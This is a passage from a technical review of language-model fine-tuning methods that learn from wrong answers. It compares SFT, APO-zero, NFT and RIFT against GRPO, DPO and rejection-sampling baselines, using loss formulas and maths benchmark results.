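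D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a model can learn from corrected answers without also being trained against the originals. SFT on the corrected answers raised the MixEval-Hard score by 0.92 points, compared with 4.39 for APO-zero, which also made the original answers less likely. The comparison may be unfair to SFT, because the SFT model's answers grew by about 6,000 characters. The researchers had cut training responses at 512 tokens, so the model may not have learned where to stop.

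#### An implicit negative policy

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, turn wrong answers into targets for a second model that exists only as a formula. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$. Its answers are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^++(1-p)\,\pi^-$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^-$ that of its wrong ones. The goal is to train a model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$. Solving for $\pi^-$ then gives an implicit model of the mistakes, $(\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi_\theta)/(1-p)$. NFT fits $\pi_\theta$ to the correct answers and the implicit model to the wrong ones. With $\rho$ as the ratio of new to old probability, the loss for a wrong answer is

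$$-\log\frac{1-p\,\rho}{1-p}$$

NFT still makes an explicit negative update because the loss falls only if $\rho$ falls, even though the method looks like supervised learning on both kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues prove that NFT is equivalent to GRPO on fresh samples, with a suitable weight on each problem.

The two methods differ when training reuses samples. GRPO stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen past a fixed limit, while NFT's penalty fades smoothly. For a problem with $p=0.25$, NFT first gives a wrong answer 0.33 times the initial weight of a correct one, and this falls to 0.03 times once the wrong answer's probability is a tenth of its starting value. Removing the wrong answer completely can lower the loss by no more than 0.29. In practice, NFT applies the formula to each token separately.

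In maths experiments on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT did significantly better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning and matched or beat GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised methods had mostly fallen behind reinforcement learning because they ignored failures. Their result supports using negative updates but doesn't show that imitation can replace them.

#### Reward-informed fine-tuning

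*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the failed answers in a loss that resembles SFT. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and adds $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the loss. A wrong answer has a reward of −0.2 and adds $0.2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, without the logarithm. This penalty can't fall below zero, so pushing down an answer that is already improbable barely reduces the loss.

Taken literally, the formula removes nearly all of the negative update. If a wrong solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. The penalty's gradient is similarly small, which leaves rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Applying the penalty to each token separately would give a real negative update, strongest on tokens with a probability near 0.5.

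Liu and colleagues had each model write eight answers to each of 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath. The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Problems | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
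| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

RIFT scored higher in every comparison, but neither baseline was a close control. When the model's answer was correct, the DPO run treated the dataset's own solution as the rejected response, so it often trained the model against correct solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used a learning rate five times higher than RIFT's. Liu and colleagues chose the lower rate to keep RIFT stable, but a lower rate also preserves more of what a model already knows. Rerunning rejection-sampling fine-tuning at the lower rate would show how much of the gain came from training on wrong answers.
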